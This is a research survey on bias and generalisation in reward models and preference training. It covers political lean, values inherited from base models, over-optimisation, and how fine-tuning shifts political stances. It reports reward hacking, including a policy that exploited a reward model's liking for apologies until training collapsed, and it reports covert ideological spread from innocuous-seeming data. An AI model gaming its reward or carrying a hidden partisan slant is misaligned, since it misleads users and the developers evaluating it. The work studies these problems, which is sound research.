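Prompting barely changed the results. Elle tried three ways of telling a reward model whose views to reflect: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, and a survey question with the group's answer filled in. None reliably brought the scores closer to the group's real opinions, and most models matched the groups better without the extra text. The differences were statistically significant, but the effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15. Developers therefore can't rely on prompting to correct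 a reward model's lean, at least with models like these, from 2024 or earlier.

Among the same reward models, UltraRM usually scored stereotyped sentences above sentences that contradicted the stereotype, while several others showed no clear preference. Newer and better models are still biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examined 27 models, 24 of which had published scores on the RewardBench benchmark. Models with higher scores tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37). Leading models favoured sentences that contradicted racial and religious stereotypes, but also sentences that repeated gender and occupational ones. These tendencies cancel out in an average, so a model with an overall bias score near zero may still be biased in every category.

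### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) shows that raters' choices do not fully determine a reward model's values. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This let them find the best and worst one-word answers without guessing them in advance. Of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

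To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers had ten leading reward models score words that psychologists had sorted by theme as answers to 54 variations of the question, half of them about the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about communion, or relationships with others, higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values. The difference was medium-sized and relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten best answers.

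On a second list, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Researchers usually associate care and fairness with liberals and give authority, loyalty and sanctity a larger place in conservative morality. Each family therefore favoured a mixture, and the difference between them does not correspond to left and right.

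Christian and colleagues then found the same pattern in the underlying language models. It appeared in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to the words, both before and after instruction tuning. They also treated the log ratio of the two models' probabilities as a reward, as DPO does.

The plain ratio has a practical flaw. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a billion in one model and one in a trillion in the other has a huge ratio, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the token's average probability:

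score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p and q are the token's probabilities in the two models. A word that rises from 20% to 40% scores 0.21, and the meaningless token scores almost zero. Comparing Gemma with Llama in this way put "Freedom" at the top of the vocabulary of about 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" at the bottom, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models that the researchers compared, and the gap generally grew with model size.

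In the final experiment, Christian and colleagues tested how much preference data it takes to remove the gap. They trained reward models on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical settings and data. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When they varied the amount of data from a second collection, it took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap.

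A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and its gap with the Llama-based model persisted after training on 106,000 preference pairs. Two published reward models also still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the base model's values.

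### Raters, pretraining or style

These studies suggest that a political lean could come from the people who judged the answers, associations from pretraining, or the style of the statements. The raters were the first suspected source. Fulay told Communications of the ACM that the team wondered whether human preference labels introduce the bias. Shibani Santurkar, who led the study that produced OpinionQA, says in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* that the opinions of annotators, and even of the companies that hire them, can enter the models.

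Researchers can't test this by comparing the open reward models, because their raters, prompts and base models all differ. The Pythia models show that a lean can appear even when no one chose between answers based on their politics or manners, but not how much raters contributed to the larger models' lean. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same base model on the same answers, with labels from raters of different political views.

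Other evidence suggests that post-training as a whole adds a political lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked three language models survey questions about policy before and after instruction tuning. The base versions were mostly near the political centre. After tuning, all three moved left, by 1.0 to 3.4 points on a scale that puts the average strong Democrat at about −3 and the average strong Republican at about +4. But instruction tuning combines example answers with preference data, so the shift could come from either. Pretraining could also have contributed, because preference training may bring out associations that a base model's answers do not show.

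The best evidence for the influence of pretraining is the controlled experiment by Christian and colleagues, who trained reward models that differed only in their base model. They showed that values can pass from a base model into a reward model, but they measured one-word answers about agency and communion, not party politics. Fulay and colleagues did measure political leanings, but they used only one family of base models, so their experiment cannot show whether a different pretraining mixture would have produced a different lean.

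In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.55 to 1 in a sample from The Pile, the text collection used to pretrain Pythia. Across the datasets they examined, right-leaning texts focused more on taxation, and left-leaning texts on renewable energy. This matches the direction of the Pythia reward models' lean on both topics, so that lean may be linked to the pretraining data.

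Most of the models that Ceron and colleagues tested had stances that correlated strongly with those in their training data. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers. These correlations suggest that training data shapes a model's stances, but they don't prove it.

Style is the hardest of the three to separate from the others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models give higher scores to phrasing typical of familiar model families, and that this signal is too entangled with content for a simple correction to remove. In TwinViews, GPT-3.5 wrote both the left-leaning and right-leaning statements, so a general preference for its phrasing should help both equally. That preference could still favour the left if GPT-3.5 wrote left-leaning statements more fluently. Rewriting each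 position in several styles, including those of human authors from both parties, would test this.

TwinViews also has no neutral answers. A reward model that scores the left-leaning statement above the right-leaning one might score a balanced summary above both, and training would then push the policy towards balance. Tam found that the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B responded to open-ended political prompts with balanced summaries, although its base version often took a side. Knowing which of two partisan statements a reward model prefers is therefore not enough to predict what stance a trained policy will express.

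## How far a reward model's judgements carry beyond its training data

In reinforcement learning, a reward model scores answers that no rater has compared, and its scores can be wrong for several reasons. The prompts and answers may resemble those in a different dataset, with other topics, writers and raters. Users may want something the raters did not, such as plain language instead of technical detail. The policy's answers also change during training, so they may become unlike any in the reward model's data.

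Most studies measure accuracy, the share of pairs in which a reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing achieves 50%.

### What comparisons can determine

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one score per answer can explain every preference. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when this is false, training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the observed ones on average, with common pairs counting for more. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 60 to 40. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If most comparisons are between A and B, A gets a higher score than B, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

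One score per answer is enough when the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come from two independent sources. The score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency among the chosen to its frequency among the rejected, so an answer three times as common among the chosen scores 1.1. The sources are probably not independent if someone writes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one.

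Even when the condition holds, a developer has only a limited number of comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues show that accuracy on new pairs then depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the true difference in score between two answers. A margin of 1 corresponds to a 73/27 vote, and a margin of 0.2 to a 55/45 vote. A reward model that misjudges the difference by 0.3 will still rank the answers correctly when the margin is 1, but may reverse them when it is 0.2.

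Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons pin down the scores that matter in the test. Take two possible reward functions, f and g, and let Δf and Δg be the gaps they give to a pair of answers. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of

average of (Δf − Δg)² over the training pairs / variance of (f − g) over the test answers to a prompt

Connectivity is low when two functions can agree on almost all the training pairs and still disagree on the test answers. Suppose the score depends only on whether an answer is harmless and whether it is detailed, and the test answers combine these traits at random. Connectivity is 0.4 if 90% of training pairs differ only in harmlessness and 10% only in detail, and 2 if the split is even.

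Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a guarantee:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

This holds for any k above zero. C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows and is larger for more flexible models. The guarantee describes the worst case. In simulations with 16 items, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and could still be poor when it was high. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

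The researchers also tested the theory on real data. For each of four datasets, they trained a new last layer on a frozen Llama 3.1 8B model, using 10,000 pairs. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, SHP uses Reddit votes, and UltraFeedback contains general instructions with ratings from GPT-4. The researchers then tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, which a leading reward model had relabelled.

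| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat both safety datasets, probably because its comparisons cover more of the differences found in UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and the advantage of matching the test. The theory does not explain why HH-RLHF was no more accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having higher values on both measures. Four datasets are also too few to separate the two causes. The margins in the table are those the reward models learned, because nobody can observe the true ones.

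### Moving to another dataset

Even datasets meant to capture the same quality can disagree. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained each reward model on one of three helpfulness datasets and tested it on all three, then did the same with three harmlessness datasets. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B after training on each helpfulness dataset's own labels.

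| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On each test, the model trained on the matching dataset did best. The datasets differ in many ways, so the study can't show which difference matters most. Preferred answers, for example, average 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. The preferred answer is usually the longer one in all three helpfulness datasets and the shorter one in the harmlessness datasets. A reward model that learned from the helpfulness datasets to favour longer answers would often be wrong on the harmlessness datasets.

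The study mainly examined weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one. Researchers use it to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues trained a small reward model on half of each dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a large model on those labels. They used Llama models with one and eight billion parameters, and Qwen models with 1.7 and eight billion.

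With the basic method, the large Llama models beat their small teachers on all six training datasets, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. The large Qwen models did so on only three. Accuracy often fell sharply on datasets a model had not been trained on. For example, the large Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 got 75.7% of pairs right on that dataset but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing.

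The weak labels account for only a small part of the shortfall. Across all the tests on another dataset, the large models scored an average of 6.4 points below a model trained on that dataset's own labels. Replacing the weak labels with the original ones would have recovered only 1.2 of those points. The paper's title also makes the result sound worse for weak-to-strong training than it is. The large model and its teacher both did worse on another dataset, but the large model still beat its teacher in 22 of the 24 tests.

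Le and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising the large model for moving its internal features away from their pretrained values. This raised its score on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as training on the original HelpSteer3 labels. The penalty did not always help. A Qwen model trained with it on HelpSteer3 slightly outperformed its teacher on that dataset but did 2.6 points worse on Anthropic Helpful. Although the penalty can preserve useful features from pretraining, it can't supply preferences missing from the training data.

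### Following a different request

Nothing in the inputs to the models in these tests indicated that the raters' standards had changed. When a user states what kind of answer they want, a reward model should be able to adjust. Zhou and Li (2026) test this with *RMGAP*, a benchmark of 1,097 instances, each with four answers to the same basic question. The answers differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model wrote a more specific prompt that makes that answer the best of the four. In one instance, about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer is best when the prompt requests a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one is best when it requests an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

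A reward model that judged only general quality would do no better than chance on this benchmark. If it ignored the request and always ranked the four answers in the same order, it would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best answer 25% of the time. Of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pairwise accuracy, 70.0%, and picked the best answer 49.2% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a far larger language model, did about equally well when asked to rank the answers, with 69.8% and 49.3%.

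Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which should not change the ranking. Skywork's model gave the same ranking for all three versions in 58% of cases, and Qwen3-235B in 16%. High consistency is not always a good sign, because a model that ignored the prompt would also give the same ranking every time.

RMGAP shows that current reward models respond to stated wishes, but not reliably. It covers only style, and language models wrote all its prompts and answers. A reward model might do better or worse when users ask for something other than a style, such as a religious perspective or the strongest argument for an unpopular policy.

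### The reward implied by DPO

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward, which is derived from a DPO policy, with explicit reward models, which are trained separately. They trained both on the same data, using three language models with two to seven billion parameters. The two did about equally well on new pairs from the training dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons, with an average advantage of 3% and a maximum of 7%.

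The difference also affected the policies trained with each reward. Lin and colleagues continued training a DPO model on its own answers, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to choose between them. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, that the result depends on how the test data differ from the training data. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, using six language models. The table shows the reward models' average accuracy.

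| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same kind of pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

Razin and colleagues attribute implicit reward models' weakness on paraphrases to how they compute rewards. An explicit reward model scores an answer using the model's internal features, which are similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token. If training makes "yes" more likely at some point in an answer, it must make other tokens, including "certainly", less likely there.

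In a simple experiment, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four phrases that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds learned to rank the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement when the wording was new.

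The researchers also tested the idea that implicit rewards do worse because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once. The implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time, although the model behind it produced no correct routes.

These results suggest that a stance learned through DPO may be tied to particular wording. On RMGAP, an explicit reward model from the Tülu 3 project got 62.7% of pairs right, compared with 55.4% for the project's DPO model of the same size. Explicit rewards did not always do better, however. Razin and colleagues' implicit rewards were ahead by almost 10 points on mathematics and code.

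### Over-optimisation

During training, the policy searches for answers with high scores, so it is especially likely to find those that the reward model overrates. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a reward model's judgements carry beyond its training data. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on labels derived from its "gold" scores. They then optimised against a proxy, using RL and best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

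The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

RL: d(a − b·log d)

where a reflects the initial benefit and b how quickly the proxy's errors take over. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gain, 1.25, at a d of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. At a d of 5, the whole gain is gone.

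Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped, while training four times on the same ones did not. A KL penalty didn't raise the best gold score at a given distance from the original model, and its effect was much like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

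*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also overoptimize, and that the formula for overoptimization in RL fits them too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

The most recent evidence clarifies how much more data can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true improvement, which grows roughly as

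√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons no longer support further optimisation. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to four billion. Improvement did grow very slowly with M, although a formula with log M instead of its square root fitted almost as well. Each increase in M also added new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so variety may explain part of the benefit. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

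In real training, the flaw a policy exploits can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. Collecting new judgements on the policy's latest answers can help, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round.

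A training run can finish without over-optimisation. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small Qwen model for 100 steps, using a judge's estimate of the probability that the model's answer was correct as the reward. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout, so the model did not learn to inflate it. But the run was short, and the questions had definite answers, unlike most questions of tone or politics.

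### Why a good benchmark score is not enough

In these studies, the best predictor of how well a reward model transfers is whether its training pairs contain the differences it will later have to judge. Clear preferences also help, because small errors are less likely to reverse them. More comparisons of the same kind bring diminishing returns, and better labels can't make up for missing kinds of comparison. A dataset's quality therefore depends on its intended use and can't be reduced to a single level. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin likewise propose comparing preference datasets on scale, label noise and information content.

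A benchmark tests only the differences its pairs contain, so it has the same limitation as a training set. If one pair in a thousand involves an unnecessary apology, a reward model that overrates apologies loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, however much it overrates them, because accuracy measures only how often it ranks pairs correctly. The effect on a policy trained with that reward model can be far larger, because a small beta (the weight on the KL penalty) magnifies the error.

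A reward model's advantage on a benchmark can even reverse in training. The survey describes reward models that reason in writing before giving a score. On validation tests, they consistently beat models that give a score directly, but they often did worse when researchers used them to train a policy.

Connectivity may also help explain why reward models built on Gemma and Llama kept different political and social values after training on the same preference data. If few pairs differ in a value, the comparisons do little to determine how the model scores it, and features inherited from the base model can determine the score instead. Similarly, if a reward model is trained to prefer harmful advice on one subject, its training pairs may not determine how it scores advice on another. To find out what a reward model will favour on a contested question, a developer has to test it on answers that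 differ on that question, including answers the policy produces during training.

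## When training data moves a model's political stances

Reward models can score one side's political statements above the other's, but users see only what the trained policy writes. Researchers therefore have to question the policy itself to learn whether training changes its stances. Bhatia and colleagues questioned their models at regular intervals during training, so they could separate the effect of SFT from that of the preference training that followed.

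### Measuring a change in stance

The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration, climate change and the death penalty. The questions come from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for the PRISM dataset. One is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The model wrote five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's stance on a topic is the average of these probabilities over that topic.

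A shift is the difference between two such averages. If support for immigration averages 0.30 before a training stage and 0.45 after it, the shift is +0.15. The three probabilities add up to one, so support can rise only if neutrality or opposition falls. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers.

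### Stances set by supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models in the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, each with three to eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on one of two public datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them politics. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real users' conversations with GPT-3.5. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model had written.

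Training on WildChat or Alpaca changed the models' stances, often very early. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 0.38, and the model was close to its most neutral within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but raised the share of supportive answers by 0.15.

These shifts match the content of the data. Among the examples most similar to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca supported the topic. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, however, 62% were refusals and only 38% discussed both sides. A model trained on WildChat may therefore appear to change its stance later simply because it stops refusing.

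### Why ordinary preference data changed less

Next, the researchers trained the fine-tuned models on about 61,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO (the variant without a reference model), and concluded that preference training caused little or no change in stance.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong. Training on UltraFeedback moved no stance on abortion by more than 0.13, but it raised support for action on climate change by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, almost entirely by replacing neutral answers. Both increases are larger than the 0.15 that training on Alpaca added to support for immigration.

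Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small shifts to a small value gap between chosen and rejected answers. With s, n and o as the probabilities that an answer is supportive, neutral or opposed, the gap between answers 1 and 2 is

√((s₁ − s₂)² + (n₁ − n₂)² + (o₁ − o₂)²)

Two answers with stance probabilities of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) have a gap of 0.14. If one answer certainly supports the topic and the other certainly opposes it, the gap is 1.41. Most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF have a gap close to zero and differ mainly in length, tone or writing style.

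If both answers in a pair take the same stance, the choice between them does not indicate which stance is better, but training on it can still change a model's stances indirectly. For example, UltraFeedback may have rewarded answers that engage with the question, which would make a model trained on WildChat refuse less often. That could explain why support for climate action rose as neutrality fell, although the study did not test this.

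### Pairs that take opposite sides

To test the effect of a wide value gap, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF prompts on the 11 topics. For each prompt, a large Qwen model wrote one answer that supported the topic or value and one that opposed it. The researchers made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supportive answer was always the chosen one and another with the labels swapped.

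The small Llama model first went through SFT on WildChat. On immigration, DPO then raised its support by 0.53 when the preference pairs favoured support, and its opposition by 0.46 when they favoured opposition. The corresponding shifts were 0.15 and 0.02 with SimPO, and 0.00 and 0.08 with PPO. The table gives the average shift towards the favoured stance across all 11 topics, calculated from the study's results for each topic.

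| Model and SFT data | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

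Preference training can greatly change a model's political stances. On abortion, DPO raised the first Llama model's support by 0.84 with one set of labels and its opposition by 0.90 with the other.

It is less clear that the algorithms themselves cause the differences between the columns, because the learning rate for DPO was 20 times the rate for PPO and SimPO. The researchers followed published recommendations for each method, so the comparison reflects common practice, but it can't show what would happen if all three trained the model equally strongly. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum when beta is the same. Here PPO had a lower beta (0.05, against 0.1 for DPO), which means a weaker penalty, so it should eventually have moved the model further.

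Bhatia and colleagues say that PPO largely preserves the stances learned in SFT, and they attribute this to its penalty for straying from the reference model. In their results for the Alpaca model, however, PPO moved stances towards opposition more than DPO did. This may be because PPO learns only from answers the policy itself writes. A model trained on WildChat may refuse or stay neutral so often that it rarely produces an opposing answer for the reward model to score. The Alpaca model takes sides more often, so it would give the reward model more of these answers to score. But the study reports identical shifts for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen on every topic, which is very unlikely to be correct, so the Alpaca result needs checking.

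The paper also says DPO strengthens stances the model already holds and only partly instils opposing ones. The Qwen model trained on WildChat fits this pattern, but the Llama model does not. On the death penalty, DPO raised the Llama model's opposition by 0.81 and its support by only 0.30, and its average shift was slightly larger towards opposition than support.

A value gap is therefore a reason to expect a shift, but it does not determine how large the shift will be. Training with SimPO raised support for climate action slightly more on UltraFeedback (0.27) than on the synthetic pairs that favoured such action (0.24), apparently from the same starting model. Differences in style and willingness to answer can matter as much as an explicit political contrast.

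### Partisan structure behind neutral answers

A model that gives neutral answers may still have internal features that track party. Tam compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences about subjects ranging from abortion to cooking a steak. For each sentence, Tam took the model's activations h at layer 18 of 32 and calculated

s = h · ω

where ω is the direction that Tam's classifier uses to tell Republican from Democratic tweets. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, and the tuned model's from −0.01 to 0.39, which is less than a quarter as wide.

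Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder on the tweets' activations and identified five features with recognisable partisan content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. These features were active on some of the 84 sentences in the base model, but on none in the tuned model.

Tam then added some of these features to the activations while each model was writing:

h′ = h + αd

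Here d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model continued the sentence "DEI programs in the federal government are" by calling them a joke. The tuned model described what the programmes are designed to do. Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan directions in the model but disconnected them from its output.

The disconnection is only partial. In earlier work, Tam pushed the same tuned model along the whole partisan direction ω, and it produced more partisan text, though sometimes for the wrong side. Neutral behaviour under ordinary prompts may therefore be easier to undo than it looks.

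The direction ω came from the tuned model, so a base model's score on it does not reliably measure partisanship. Adding αd changes s by α(d · ω) in any model, so the equal changes in score that Tam reports for the base and tuned models follow from arithmetic and do not show that the models handle the added feature similarly. The study compares only one base model with its tuned version, which Meta trained with several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. The comparison cannot show which of these made the answers neutral, though the results on WildChat make SFT a plausible candidate.

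### Early attempts to give a model a political side

Training on openly political data can shift a model's political stances. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) used SFT to turn GPT-3.5 Turbo into two models, RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT. RightWingGPT's training data contained 31,848 pieces of text, including articles from *National Review*, extracts from writers such as Thomas Sowell, and synthetic right-leaning answers to political questions. LeftWingGPT's contained 34,434, including articles from *The New Yorker* and extracts from Joseph Stiglitz. On political orientation tests, each model moved in the intended direction.

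Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, obtained similar results using far less data and DPO as well as SFT. They started with posts from Truth Social, a network popular with conservatives, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model selected suitable posts, turned each into an instruction, and wrote one answer that fitted the target ideology and one that contradicted it. In one right-leaning pair, the instruction was a question about how the model checks its sources. The chosen answer relied on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one on outlets such as the *New York Times* and the BBC.

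Agiza and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on either 2,800 right-leaning preference pairs or 2,300 left-leaning ones. Each set moved the model towards the intended side, both in GPT-4's ratings of its answers and on the Political Compass, an online test. The training required little computing power because they used LoRA, a method that trains only small added components. Both the training answers and the test questions were openly political, with questions about Donald Trump and the Republican Party, for example. The results show that preference pairs can teach partisanship, but not whether it spreads to subjects missing from the training data.

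### From economics to other subjects

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested this kind of spread with SFT. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. When asked about the best tax base, for instance, Claude stressed the economic cost of taxing capital in the right-leaning answer, recommended taxing capital income and wealth to reduce inequality in the left-leaning one, and weighed efficiency against fairness in the balanced one. The researchers told Claude to avoid parties, politicians and culture-war topics, and they reviewed every answer. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks for fine-tuning.

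They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of 200 answers, with four passes through the data. Each training example contained only a question and its answer, with no rejected alternative and no description of the perspective behind the answer.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked each model about other subjects, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). For a prompt p and a dimension k, such as social values, the shift is

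Δₖ(p) = average rating after fine-tuning − average rating before

Averaging this shift over the prompts in a category shows how far the model moved on that subject. Graham and colleagues define breadth as the range of categories in which the shift is significantly different from zero. The table gives some of the results, where negative numbers mean shifts to the right.

| Subject of the test questions | Right-leaning economics | Balanced economics | Left-leaning economics |
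|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Education | −0.21 | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Hobbies and other neutral subjects | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

Training on the right-leaning answers moved the model by an average of −0.20 across the ten main categories, and training on the left-leaning ones moved it by +0.20. Both shifts were significant in every category. The models also moved on everyday matters such as consumer preferences, but hardly at all on questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

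Some answers were extreme. When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-leaning model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences instead of discrimination. The left-leaning model, when asked to make the best case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it.

GPT-4.1 judged answers from versions of itself, which could have distorted the ratings. However, results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judges had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 across models and subjects. The judges agreed less on the size of the shifts, with the left-leaning model's average shift ranging from +0.15 with Claude Sonnet 5 to +0.24 with GPT-4o. The confidence intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the fine-tuning.

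### Amplification

A model that reads a few right-leaning answers in its prompt may also start to lean right, without any training. Graham and colleagues therefore gave the original GPT-4.1 five examples from a training set and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They define amplification as the gap between the two effects:

amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from examples in the prompt

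On new economics questions, the examples alone produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. Right-leaning examples shifted answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 after fine-tuning, and left-leaning examples by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On other subjects, left-leaning examples produced an average shift of about +0.15, so fine-tuning added only about 0.05. Right-leaning examples produced almost no average shift (−0.01), so nearly all of fine-tuning's −0.20 effect was amplification. On criminal justice, right-leaning examples moved the answers slightly left (+0.07).

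Putting examples in a prompt therefore takes less compute than fine-tuning but only partly predicts what fine-tuning will do. A developer who tested the right-leaning answers this way would have missed most of the change on other subjects. Amplification also does not isolate the effect of training, because the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples and the prompted model was given only five.

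### The shift from balanced answers

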